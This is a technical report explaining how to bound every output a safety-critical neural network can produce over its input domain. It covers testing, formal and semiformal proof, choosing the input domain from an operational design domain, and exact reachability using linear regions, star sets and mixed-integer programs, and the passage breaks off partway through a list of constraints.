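# Bounding everything a safety-critical neural network can output over its whole input domain

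## The image of a network and three ways to study it

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Training adjusts the numerical weights of those units until the function does some task well, such as recognising a pedestrian or predicting how nearby cars will move. Engineers who want to use a network in a safety-critical system, one whose failure can threaten human lives, need to know how well it does that task and which outputs it can produce, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

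Once training has ended and the weights stay put, the network is a fixed function f. The *input domain* X is the set of inputs over which someone makes a claim about f; choosing it well is a difficulty of its own. The *image* is the set of all outputs that f produces as its input ranges over X:

f(X) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }

The *safe set* S contains the outputs that engineers have judged not hazardous. The safety claim is f(X) ⊆ S, meaning that every output the network can produce on its permitted inputs is safe. A single x in X with f(x) outside S makes the claim false.

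### A network small enough to check by hand

The running example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, so its domain is a square. Its hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its output is y = h1 + h2. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

At the input (0.5, 0.25) the two sums are 0.75 and 0.25, both positive, so y = 1. At (0.5, −1) they are −0.5 and 1.5. ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero, so y = 1.5. At (−1, 0.5) both sums are negative, so y = 0.

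The image therefore contains 0, 1 and 1.5. It also contains every value between them, because y changes continuously as the input moves across the square. It contains no negative values, because y is the sum of two numbers that are each at least zero. We can't tell from the three runs whether any input raises y to 2 or 3.

### Accuracy and local robustness

Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy, which is the share of labelled examples held out from training that it gets right. Because accuracy is an average over a finite sample, a network can score 99.9 per cent and still produce a dangerous output on the remaining 0.1 per cent, or on an input unlike any in the sample. Conversely, a useless network can satisfy f(X) ⊆ S by returning the same harmless output for every input.

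Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, found that good data did not guarantee safe outputs from a motion predictor for highway driving. The predictor took 84 input variables, covering the car's own speed profile, the nearest surrounding vehicles and the condition of the road, and suggested a lateral velocity and an acceleration. It was required never to suggest a large leftward velocity while another vehicle was on the left. This requirement applies only to particular inputs, but the notation can express it if X contains only the situations with a vehicle on the left and S contains only the small leftward velocities.

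The team first checked that the training data contained no examples of the forbidden manoeuvre. They trained several networks of different sizes on that data, then computed the largest lateral velocity each could output in situations where the manoeuvre was forbidden. For the five networks whose maximum they found, the values were 0.69, 0.47, 2.11, 1.96 and 1.73 metres per second. The team was surprised that not all of the networks were guaranteed to meet the safety property. All had been trained on the same clean data, so the difference lay in how each behaved between and beyond the examples, which an accuracy score does not measure.

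Local robustness is a stronger property than accuracy, and researchers can prove it. A network is locally robust at an input x0 if its output stays acceptable for every input within some small distance of x0. If each coordinate of the example network's input varies by up to 0.1 around (−0.5, 0), both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 stay at or below −0.3, so y = 0 throughout the neighbourhood. This proves robustness at (−0.5, 0) and covers infinitely many inputs. But if outputs above 1 count as hazardous, the network still violates the safety claim, because it returns 1.5 at (0.5, −1).

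Proving robustness around individual points cannot practically cover the whole input domain when a network has many inputs. If each neighbourhood spans a tenth of each input's range, 100 of them cover a domain with two inputs, but a domain with 84 inputs needs 10^84.

### Kurd and Kelly's five goals

In 2003, Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, gave an early statement of why the whole set of outputs matters. Networks already had uses in medicine, industrial control and defence, but only in advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for giving them more. The two York computer scientists sketched what such an argument, a *safety case*, would have to establish. Its goals were these:

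- G1: the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context. This is the top goal, and the other four support it.
- G2: the network has correctly learned the function it is meant to perform, or at least a part of that function whose hazards engineers can identify and control.
- G3: its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even while it learns.
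- G4: it tolerates faults in its inputs, a fault being an input outside the specified input set.
- G5: it does not create hazardous outputs.

Kurd and Kelly defined a hazardous output as one "outside a specified set or target function". With S as the specified set, G5 is the claim that f(X) lies inside S. They required the output to stay harmless whatever the integrity of the input, and mentioned output monitors and bounds as possible ways to achieve this. G3 also bears on the claim, because a network that keeps learning in service becomes a new function with each update, and a result about the old weights no longer applies. One remedy they suggested was to allow learning during development and forbid it after deployment, which makes f a fixed function.

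Kurd and Kelly's main complaint was that nobody could analyse a network's behaviour from the inside, in a "white-box" way. Developers relied instead on test sets and an overall error figure, and could neither explain individual outputs nor search systematically for hazards. British defence standards of the time divided the arguments for safety-critical software into analytical arguments and arguments from testing. They held that a highly critical application would need both, and that there were no analytical arguments for networks.

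The complaint combines two issues that later work has separated. Anyone with the network file can read every weight, but there was no way to derive a statement about the network's behaviour from them. Meeting G2 may well require someone to understand what the parts of the network do. Meeting G5 requires less, because a bound on the output can follow from arithmetic on the weights even if no one can say what any hidden unit represents. The argument above that y is never negative is a small example.

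### Testing

Testing means running f on chosen inputs and checking the results. Each output belongs to the image, so the outputs collected so far form an *inner bound*, a set that the network is known to reach. One output outside S refutes the safety claim, but proving the claim by testing requires running f on every input in X.

Tests almost never cover the whole input domain. Richard Mallah wrote in *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's survey of open research problems, that the domains and ranges of AI systems are "much too large to test exhaustively or even representatively". If a computer stores the two inputs of the example network as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the square contains about 4.5 × 10^18 distinct input pairs, and a machine that tried a billion of them each second would need 144 years. For the highway predictor, trying just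 two values of each of its 84 inputs at the same rate would take about 600 million years. Mallah still saw value in testing, because well-chosen tests catch representative failures. But he thought that unit tests, the small checks used in ordinary software development, could not be relied on to provide assurance for AI agents.

Modified condition/decision coverage, one of the rules for deciding when ordinary software has been tested enough, requires tests that exercise the conditions at every branch of a program. Cheng and colleagues showed that the rule doesn't work for neural networks. How hard it is to satisfy depends on the function the units use, a design choice that has little to do with safety. If the units use a smooth function such as the arctangent, the program has no branches and a single test satisfies the rule. If they use ReLU, every unit is an if-then-else statement, and the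 number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of units, which makes the rule practically impossible to satisfy.

### Formal proof

A formal method reasons about all of X at once. Garavel and Graf (2013) distinguish formal methods from testing in the same way in *Formal Methods for Safe and Secure Computers Systems*, a study for Germany's information security office. They write that formal methods aim to analyse all possible executions of a system rather than a few, which is essential for proving mathematically that the system works properly instead of estimating the probability that it does.

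The most ambitious version is *exact analysis*, which returns the image itself or its true extreme values. Often a proof can make do with an *outer bound*, a set proved to contain the image and possibly larger than it. The sets then nest:

inner bound ⊆ f(X) ⊆ outer bound

If the outer bound lies inside S, so does the image, and the safety claim holds. If part of the bound lies outside S, the question stays open, because the network may have an unsafe output or the bound may just be too loose. Garavel and Graf describe the same approach for a variable whose exact value is out of reach, which is to compute as small a domain as possible that contains the value. For the largest highway predictor, Cheng and colleagues ran out of time looking for the maximum lateral velocity, but in about three hours they proved that it could never exceed 3 metres per second. This bound proves safety only if S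 includes every lateral velocity the bound allows.

A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), an International Electrotechnical Commission specification on mathematical techniques for safety-related software, gives similar definitions and calls an algorithm complete if it always proves a property that holds. A method that relies on loose outer bounds can be sound without being complete. It typically fails by raising a false alarm, meaning that it cannot prove a safe network safe. This kind of failure is preferable in safety work because it wastes time, whereas wrongly declaring a property proved can lead to deaths.

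*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains why verification tools must give up full automation, generality or completeness. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks of fixed size, because they are restricted programs made of finitely many linear pieces, and complete methods for them exist. The obstacle is then computing time, since many verification problems that are solvable in principle take exponential time, as Garavel and Graf note.

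A proof also covers only its own statement. Urban and Miné point out that a tool may be sound only for an idealised version of a program, such as one that computes with real numbers where the actual machine rounds, and they hold that a tool must make such limits explicit. The property itself can also be wrong. *Forbench* (Yang, Che and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking chip designs, gives the example of a multiplier that should raise a "valid" signal when its result is ready, between one and eight clock cycles after it starts. The natural formal version of this property accepts a design that raises the signal one cycle too early, as long as the signal and the right answer coincide at some later moment in the window. The proof then succeeds even though any circuit that reads the result at the first signal gets a wrong number. The corresponding mistake for a network is a badly chosen S.

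### What "semi-formal" means

Some work falls between testing and full proof and uses elements of both. The obvious name for it, "semi-formal", is ambiguous because it already has one meaning in functional safety, the field concerned with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and another in chip design.

In functional safety, "semi-formal" describes a language. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary that opens the car industry's standard ISO 26262, defines semi-formal notation as a description technique whose syntax is completely defined but whose semantics can be incomplete. ISO's examples include UML, a family of diagrams for software design. ASAM's *Safety Concept Description Language* (2021) is a semi-formal notation made for ISO 26262 safety concepts. ISO defines semi-formal verification as verification based on such a description, for example generating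 test inputs from a semi-formal model and checking whether the system behaves as the model does. This procedure involves no proof. The standard nonetheless highly recommends semi-formal methods for specification and architectural design at the two strictest of its four integrity levels, according to itemis' *ISO 26262*, a software vendor's glossary.

ISO 26262 is an adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 has a category of recommended techniques called "semi-formal methods", with its own table (IEC, 1997). The category's boundaries are unclear. Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist writing for RVS, objected that "formal methods" covers hundreds of different techniques. He would count reliability block diagrams, which show how a system's reliability depends on its components, as a formal method, though the standard might class them as "semi-formal".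 *Verification and Validation of Automated Systems’ Safety and Security* (2022), from the European research project VALU3S, distinguishes semi-formal methods by their use of languages that are "not fully mathematically grounded".

Chip designers use "semi-formal" for a kind of search that, according to Mony (2020) in *Semi-Formal Verification*, a lecture at the University of Texas, tries to combine the completeness of formal techniques with the speed and capacity of simulation. His example is a queue inside a chip that must never overflow. Exhaustive search from the empty queue cannot look enough clock cycles ahead to fill it, and simulation fills it only by chance. So the engineer simulates until the queue is a quarter full and starts the exhaustive search from there. The method finds deep bugs, but IBM (2013), which builds such tools, told an audience that it "only yields bounded proofs",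 meaning proofs that cover only a fixed number of cycles. Mony calls deciding whether that number is large enough "more Art than Science".

Grimm, Lettnin and Hübner (2018), in *A Scalable Approach for Hardware Semiformal Verification*, joined the two halves differently. Their tool runs the chip's software in simulation, records the values in influential registers, and passes those values to a proof engine as assumptions, which reduces the number of states the engine must consider. They tested it on a prototype communications gateway for cars. The proof engine alone could not finish the gateway's Ethernet controller within an hour, but with three registers constrained it finished in 157 seconds. On the complete gateway, unfinished properties fell from 2,493 to 34, though only after the team excluded the inside of the processor, which they never managed to verify. They acknowledge that too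 many constraints can make real errors unreachable. A property proved with a register held at its simulated value is proved only for that value, and extending it to other values takes a further argument.

Each tradition is informal in a different way. A UML diagram leaves some of its meaning open. A chip design has an exact meaning, but the search may cover only part of its behaviour, and only under certain assumptions. Networks are like chips in this respect, because the weights and the ReLU rule define f exactly. From here on, this report therefore uses *semiformal analysis* in a sense close to the hardware one, to mean analysis that combines proved steps with steps that rest on sampling, assumptions or expert judgement. It adds the requirement that the analysis must make clear which steps are proved and which are not.

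For the example network, an analyst might report that y is never below 0, citing the two-line argument, and that the largest value in ten thousand random runs was c. Only the lower limit is proved, because untested inputs could give values above c. If the analyst wrote only "y lies between 0 and c", a reader would assume both limits were proved.

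## What counts as the full input domain

A proved bound on a network's outputs holds only for the inputs in X. The example network has no constant terms, so doubling both inputs doubles its output. The input (0.5, −1) gives 1.5, and (1, −2) gives 3. Suppose an engineer proves that y stays below some limit c on the square from −1 to 1, but the sensors in service deliver values from −2 to 2. The output can then go as high as 2c, even though the proof is still correct for the smaller square.

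### Inputs that are physical quantities

The full input domain is easiest to define when a network takes a few measured quantities with known limits as inputs. Much of the research uses ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system under development that tells pilots to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers computed the best advice for a grid of situations and stored it in a table. The table takes up gigabytes, so researchers trained small networks to reproduce it.

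In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied two simplified open-source versions, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. Each network in the turning version takes as input the distance to the other aircraft (0 to 56,000 feet), its bearing and its relative heading (both −180 to 180 degrees). X is the set of all combinations of these three values, a three-dimensional box.

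A box with limits taken from an aviation standard can still be too small or too large. The turning networks fix the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. A perfect result for these networks therefore does not apply to faster traffic.

A box is too large when the quantities it bounds depend on one another. In high-altitude airspace, the standards expect an aircraft approaching from behind to close at no more than 400 knots, while two aircraft meeting head-on can close at 1,200. A box that treated closing speed and direction as independent would include aircraft overtaking at three times the expected maximum. If the network gave bad advice only for those inputs, the safety proof would fail because of encounters that don't happen. The exact limits also matter because a network can reach its worst outputs at the edge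 of its domain.

### Trying every input

A digital system can receive only finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could run the network on all of them. At a million runs per second, doing so would take the following times.

| Input | Distinct inputs | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| Two 16-bit numbers | 4.3 × 10^9 | 72 minutes |
| Five 32-bit numbers | 2^160, or 1.5 × 10^48 | 5 × 10^34 years |
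| A 28 by 28 greyscale image | about 10^1888 | 4 × 10^1874 years |
| A 20-token prompt, 100,000-word vocabulary | 10^100 | 3 × 10^86 years |

(A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text.) A computer a billion times faster would reduce each power-of-ten exponent by only nine. In 13 days, one machine can cover every possible input if the input totals about 40 bits or less, and a thousand machines can do the same for about 50 bits.

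Engineers can sometimes bring a network within this limit by changing the system around it. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) put a rounding step in front of a collision-avoidance network to move every incoming value to the nearest point on the original table's grid. Their networks take five inputs, for which 32-bit numbers would allow the 2^160 combinations above, but the grid has only 860,672 points. Running the larger of their two networks on every point took 0.87 seconds, whereas a conventional verifier needed 171 seconds to check a single safety property.

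If q is the rounding step, the deployed function is f(q(x)), and its image over the entire box is the set of outputs at the grid points, which can be found exactly by running the network on every one. If these runs use the same program and arithmetic as the deployed system, they also avoid the gap between ideal and machine arithmetic that Urban and Miné warned of. But the result does not cover the original f between grid points, so it no longer covers the deployed system if someone later removes the rounding step. It also does not show whether rounded inputs still produce good advice, for which Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations.

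*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extended the idea from single pieces of advice to whole encounters. It rounded the state of the aircraft, worked backwards from the unsafe states, and found that the compressed network was unsafe.

Christensen and colleagues used enumeration to repair networks as well as check them. They ran each turning network on all 53,792 points of its grid and each climbing network on all 4,053,465. On average, the turning networks matched the original table at 99.65 per cent of points and the climbing networks at 97.77 per cent. Wherever a network's answer differed, they stored the table's answer in a list that the system checks first. The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point, although a real encounter between points gets the answer for the nearest one. They estimate that the full specification of ACAS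 Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system. Checking those at a million per second would take 20 minutes, so enumeration would still be practical, though the stored list would probably grow a great deal.

### The box of all pixel values

A camera network's inputs also have known limits, usually 0 and 1 for each pixel, so the box of all pixel values is easy to write down. It is the wrong domain, however, because nearly every image in it is noise. In a photograph, most pixels differ from their left-hand neighbour by at most a tenth of the full range, except at the edges of objects. A 28 by 28 image has 756 such pairs of neighbours. If pixel values are chosen at random, each pair has at most a 0.2 probability of being this close, so fewer than one image in 10^528 in the box meets the condition for every pair.

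Training does little to control a network's outputs on images unlike the training data. A verifier searching the whole box can set every pixel independently, so it can almost always find an image that produces an unsafe output. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that this search always produced counterexamples, such as images without any texture, which experts rejected as too far from anything a car would see. Unlike the false alarms that loose bounds cause, these are images on which the network does give an unsafe output, and the mistake is in the choice of X.

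Researchers often avoid including noise by verifying only small neighbourhoods of chosen images. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) takes the domain of its collision-avoidance networks from their operating envelope. For handwritten digits and small photographs, it lets each pixel change by at most 12 steps out of 256 from a chosen image. The collision-avoidance results can cover every input the network is meant to handle, whereas the image results concern a form of local robustness. Larger neighbourhoods include noise again. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a neighbourhood large enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera can form.

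A better domain starts from the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which a system is specified to work, such as motorway driving by day in light fog. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, treat a camera as a function h(s, ξ), where s is the state of the vehicle and ξ stands for surroundings such as lighting and weather. In that notation the right domain is

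X = { h(s, ξ) : (s, ξ) in the ODD }

For the collision-avoidance networks, h passes the measurements on almost unchanged, so the ranges in the ODD give the box directly. Nobody can write down h for a real camera on a real road, so any practical method has to use a substitute for it.

### Bounding a late layer from data

Cheng, Huang and colleagues used data. They worked on a network from the carmaker Audi that reads camera images and computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to show, for example, that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Two things stood in the way: the network was too large to analyse whole, and no one can express "the road bends to the right" as a constraint on pixels. Their method has five steps:

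1. Cut the network at a layer close to the output.
2. Run the training images through the first part and record the smallest and largest value of each unit at the cut. Where these ranges are too loose, also record the range of differences between neighbouring units. Together the ranges define a set B.
3. Train a small second network that reads the same late-layer values and answers whether the road in the image bends to the right.
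4. Use an exact solver to look for any point in B where the second network answers yes and the remaining layers produce an unsafe output.
5. In operation, check for every image whether the late-layer values lie in B, and raise a warning if they don't.

The example network is small enough to show the idea without the second network. Its layer before the output holds two values, h1 and h2. In the three runs described earlier, (h1, h2) was (0.75, 0.25), (0, 1.5) and (0, 0), so the recorded ranges are 0 to 0.75 for h1 and 0 to 1.5 for h2. Since y = h1 + h2, y cannot exceed 2.25 while both values stay in range. At the input (1, 1), h1 is 2, which is above its recorded range, so the check raises a warning.

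If the solver finds no counterexample in step 4, it has proved that the property holds for every point in B, including combinations of values that no training image produced. The method assumes that every image within the ODD leads to a point in B. Step 5 checks this for each image as it arrives, and the proof applies to every image that passes. If many images fail, the car gets frequent warnings, and the system needs a safe response to them.

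The proof also assumes that the second network detects every road that bends to the right, and nothing checks this in operation. If the network fails to detect such a bend, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability of such a miss and weaken the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, provided that the first network's outputs are safe on any training images the second network misses. Since γ has to be estimated from data, this part of the argument depends on sampling, which makes the whole analysis semiformal.

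The team used images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway and proved, under these assumptions, that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and suspected a weakness in the network itself. The method also failed for properties involving vehicles in adjacent lanes, because the second network detected those vehicles little better than chance. The late layers had probably discarded the information, and a condition can be expressed at a late layer only if the network still represents it there.

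### Domains from scenes and renderers

A computer model of the scene can also replace h. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) represents a scene as coloured triangles and computes an "interval image" for a region of camera positions, which gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values instead of a single colour. The algorithm calculates where each triangle can appear and how near it can be, discards triangles that are certainly hidden at a given pixel, and combines the colours of the rest. The paper proves that the interval image contains every image the camera can take from the region.

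They then used a verifier to find every direction the steering network could output for the interval image, moved the region forward for those directions, and repeated these steps until the vehicle reached its target or hit something. Analysing 10.5 metres of travel in one scene with 95,850 edges took about 76 hours. Five attempts at 25.5 metres produced no answer within 20 hours.

The proof covers only the modelled scene, in which nothing moves and the camera always points the same way. The interval image also has a small version of the pixel-box problem. Each pixel varies within its range independently of the others, so the image includes mixtures that no single camera position would show. Splitting the region into smaller pieces narrows the ranges. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes similar sets for scenes made of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that software can fit to photographs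 of a real place. It allows for a set of scenes as well as a range of camera poses, but a proof still applies to the real place only to the extent that the splats match it.

Ghalan and colleagues took a narrower domain from a renderer. They trained small steering networks in the driving simulator CARLA and captured pairs of images from the same camera positions, one clear and one in fog, at night or in low sun. Their domain at each position is the line between the two images:

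x(s) = x_clear + s (x_condition − x_clear), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

This replaces thousands of independent pixels with one number, and the verifier bounds the steering for all values of s at once. The team averaged the steering deviation along the road and compared it with a tolerance, the steady deviation that would use up the car's room in its lane. For a network trained only in clear conditions on an urban road, full fog caused a deviation of 0.69 times the tolerance, but a blend at s = 0.41 caused 1.01 times. Low sun caused 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. Someone who checked only the two end images would have passed the network in both conditions.

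These intermediate failures call for caution because a half-and-half blend of a clear image and a foggy one is not the same as a picture of thinner fog, and Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths. The car left its lane on every lap in full fog and full low sun, even though the computed deviation was within tolerance, so the calculation must be incomplete there too. One possible cause is that the domain contains images only from the captured positions, while a drifting car's camera records the road from other positions.

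Such a domain is hard to build, as the team's abandoned attempts show. A standard fog formula matched the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but it changed the network's output far more than the rendered fog did. The team left out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random, and a line between two images cannot represent that randomness.

### Domains from learned generators

A third substitute for h is a network trained to produce camera images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that account for other variation between images.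 When the generator's output feeds directly into the controller, the two form a single network with four inputs, and X is a box again.

This worked only after severe simplification. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original project reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, then replaced the generator with a smaller network that imitated it. The meaning of the domain is also unclear. A GAN's extra inputs have no direct physical meaning, as Akinwande and colleagues note, so a box of their values does not correspond to any definite range of lighting or weather.

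Their own generator takes physical quantities instead. They tested it on an emergency braking system, which must stop a car before it hits an obstacle, and divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an earlier GAN for greyscale images, their procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. With their new generator for colour images, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, leaving 1,825 unresolved.

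However, the complete result depends on the greyscale GAN, which produces poorer images than the new colour generator. On images held back from training, the GAN scored 0.449 for structural similarity and the colour generator scored 0.823, where 1 means identical. The GAN reproduced the average brightness of the scene but lost its structure. Settling every cell is therefore weak evidence about a real car, whose camera produces images that this GAN does not.

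A proof about the generator carries over fully to the camera only if the generator can produce every image the camera can take within the ODD. A similarity score cannot establish this because it is an average over a sample. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it on simulated images. An object that never appeared in training, such as a mattress on the road, would probably be missing from the domain.

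### Gaps between the domain and the ODD

These omissions matter in practice for certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for AI in aircraft, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the ODD of the AI component as central to them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) states that current guidance requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of that ODD, and that existing methods struggle when it has many dimensions.

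An ODD can be written in different ways. Developers of self-driving cars describe theirs through scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this practice with its own approach for aircraft. Even for the same collision-avoidance system, Christensen and colleagues found one ODD that listed the ranges of the network's inputs and another that included weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. Only the ODD that lists input ranges translates directly into X.

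The ODD also differs from the range of the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that an input can be unlike the training data and still lie within the ODD, where the network should handle it correctly. If a car's ODD includes snow but its training images don't, the first snowfall may well trigger the late-layer check of Cheng, Huang and colleagues, even though the car is still within its ODD. Networks also make mistakes on inputs that closely resemble their training data.

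A result for one ODD also does not carry over to another. Ghalan and colleagues trained clear-weather networks for a motorway and for an urban road with tighter corners. In fog, the motorway network passed both the proof and the driving test, and the urban one failed both. The team ruled out network size and image resolution as explanations and attributed the difference to the roads.

Outside the operational design domain (ODD), there may be no proof of what the network can output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car developed for the European market encountering a Chinese traffic sign. The network that reads signs will still return an answer, because it accepts any array of pixels of the right size. A separate monitor is needed to detect that the car has left its ODD.

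## Computing the image exactly

The three runs of the example network gave outputs of 0, 1 and 1.5, but did not show whether any input produces 2 or 3. Exact analysis can settle this because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, and the image of each piece is easy to compute. However, the number of pieces can be very large.

### Linear regions

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer, plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is *active* when z is positive and *inactive* when z is negative. Once we know which units are active, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Mathematicians call such a function affine, but verification researchers usually call it "linear".

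The inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive units form a *linear region*. A unit in the first layer switches where z = 0, which is a straight line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. Within each region the earlier layers create, the z of a later unit is also linear, so the unit can only divide the region along a flat boundary.

A *polytope* is a bounded convex shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a triangle or a cube. If the input domain is a polytope, so is every linear region, because a flat cut through a polytope splits it into two smaller ones. A linear function turns a polytope into a polytope, so the image of the whole domain is a finite union of polytopes, one for each region.

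In the example network, the two units switch along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0. These are the diagonals of the square, and they divide it into four triangles that meet at (0, 0).

| Triangle | Other two corners | Active units | Output | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 1), (1, −1) | h1 and h2 | y = 2x1 | 0 to 2 |
| Top | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | h1 | y = x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| Bottom | (1, −1), (−1, −1) | h2 | y = x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
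| Left | (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | none | y = 0 | 0 |

A linear function on a triangle has its largest and smallest values at the corners, so evaluating it at the three corners gives its range on that triangle. The image is exactly [0, 2], so no input in the square produces 3. The input (1, 0) produces the maximum, 2.

### Propagating a set through the layers

With two units there are only four patterns to consider. With 300 units there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, and most of them may not correspond to any input. Practical algorithms therefore find the regions as they go, by passing the whole input set through the network one layer at a time:

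1. Start with the polytope of permitted inputs.
2. Apply the layer's weights and constants to the entire set, which gives another polytope.
3. For each unit, check whether its value can be both positive and negative within the set. If it can, cut the set in two where the value is zero.
4. In the part where the value is negative, set it to zero.
5. Pass every piece on to the next layer and repeat. After the last layer, the union of the pieces is the image.

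In the example, the first layer's weights turn the square into a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2) in (z1, z2) coordinates. Cutting the diamond along both axes gives four triangles. The triangle where both values are positive is unchanged. The one where only z1 is positive collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and the one where only z2 is positive onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The remaining triangle shrinks to the point (0, 0). The output layer adds the two coordinates, which again gives [0, 2].

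Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) described a method of this kind in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* and used it to check safety. If linear inequalities describe the unsafe outputs, solving a linear program shows whether a piece of the image overlaps them. Since the pieces make up the exact image, any overlap is a real violation.

*Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to a network that controls a machine, where the outputs at one moment affect the inputs at the next. The derivations in both papers set negative values to zero, but the final formulas for layers with both active and inactive units mistakenly omit this step. A program that followed those formulas would return negative numbers where the network returns zeros.

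Both versions also go through every sign pattern of a layer, which for 50 units means about 10^15 patterns for each incoming polytope. Cutting on one unit at a time avoids most of this work, because a unit that cannot change sign within a piece needs no cut.

### Star sets

Applying the weights to a polytope can itself be slow. If a list of inequalities describes the polytope and the weights reduce the number of dimensions, computing the new list means eliminating variables, which can produce a very large number of new inequalities. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this by representing each piece as a *star set*:

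{ c + α1 v1 + … + αm vm : Cα ≤ d }

Here c is a centre point, v1 to vm are direction vectors, and α1 to αm are coefficients that must satisfy the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. Each step of the algorithm becomes simple:

- To apply weights W and constants b, replace c with Wc + b and each v with Wv. The inequalities stay the same.
- To cut the set where a unit changes sign, make two copies and add one inequality on the coefficients to each.
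- To set a unit's value to zero, put a zero in that position of c and of every v.

The square in the example is a star with centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −1 and 1. After the first layer's weights, the directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Cutting on the first unit makes two copies of the star, one with the added constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 0 and the other with α1 + α2 ≤ 0. In the second copy, the first coordinate becomes zero, so the directions change to (0, 1) and (0, −1). Cutting both copies on the second unit and applying the output weights gives four stars, with outputs 2α1, α1 + α2, α1 − α2 and 0. These are the four formulas in the table, because α1 and α2 are still the original inputs x1 and x2. If a star contains an unsafe output, the coefficients that produce it are therefore the inputs that cause it.

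The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that applying a linear map takes less computation with stars than with polytopes written as inequalities. The number of stars can still double at every unit, so N units can produce up to 2^N stars. Tran and colleagues found far fewer in practice. In one test on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 units, the exact image had 421 stars.

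The exact method had less success with networks that have 784 inputs and read images of handwritten digits. It was used to find the largest change to every pixel that provably left the network's answer the same. It found this limit for a network of 140 units, but did not finish within an hour for networks of 250 units or more. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) extended star sets to convolutional networks, the standard design for images, but the exact version has the same exponential worst case.

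### Finding only the extreme outputs

Engineers often need only the largest or smallest value of an output. For the highway motion predictor, the requirement was a limit on leftward velocity, so computing the maximum leftward velocity was enough. When a network has a single output and the domain is a box, the image is the interval between the two extremes, because the output changes continuously. With several outputs, the extremes of each one give only a box that contains the image.

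A linear program finds the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. ReLU is not linear, but a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent it exactly. Suppose a unit's sum z always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Let h be the unit's output and δ a variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. The constraints are:

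- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ uδ
- h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)
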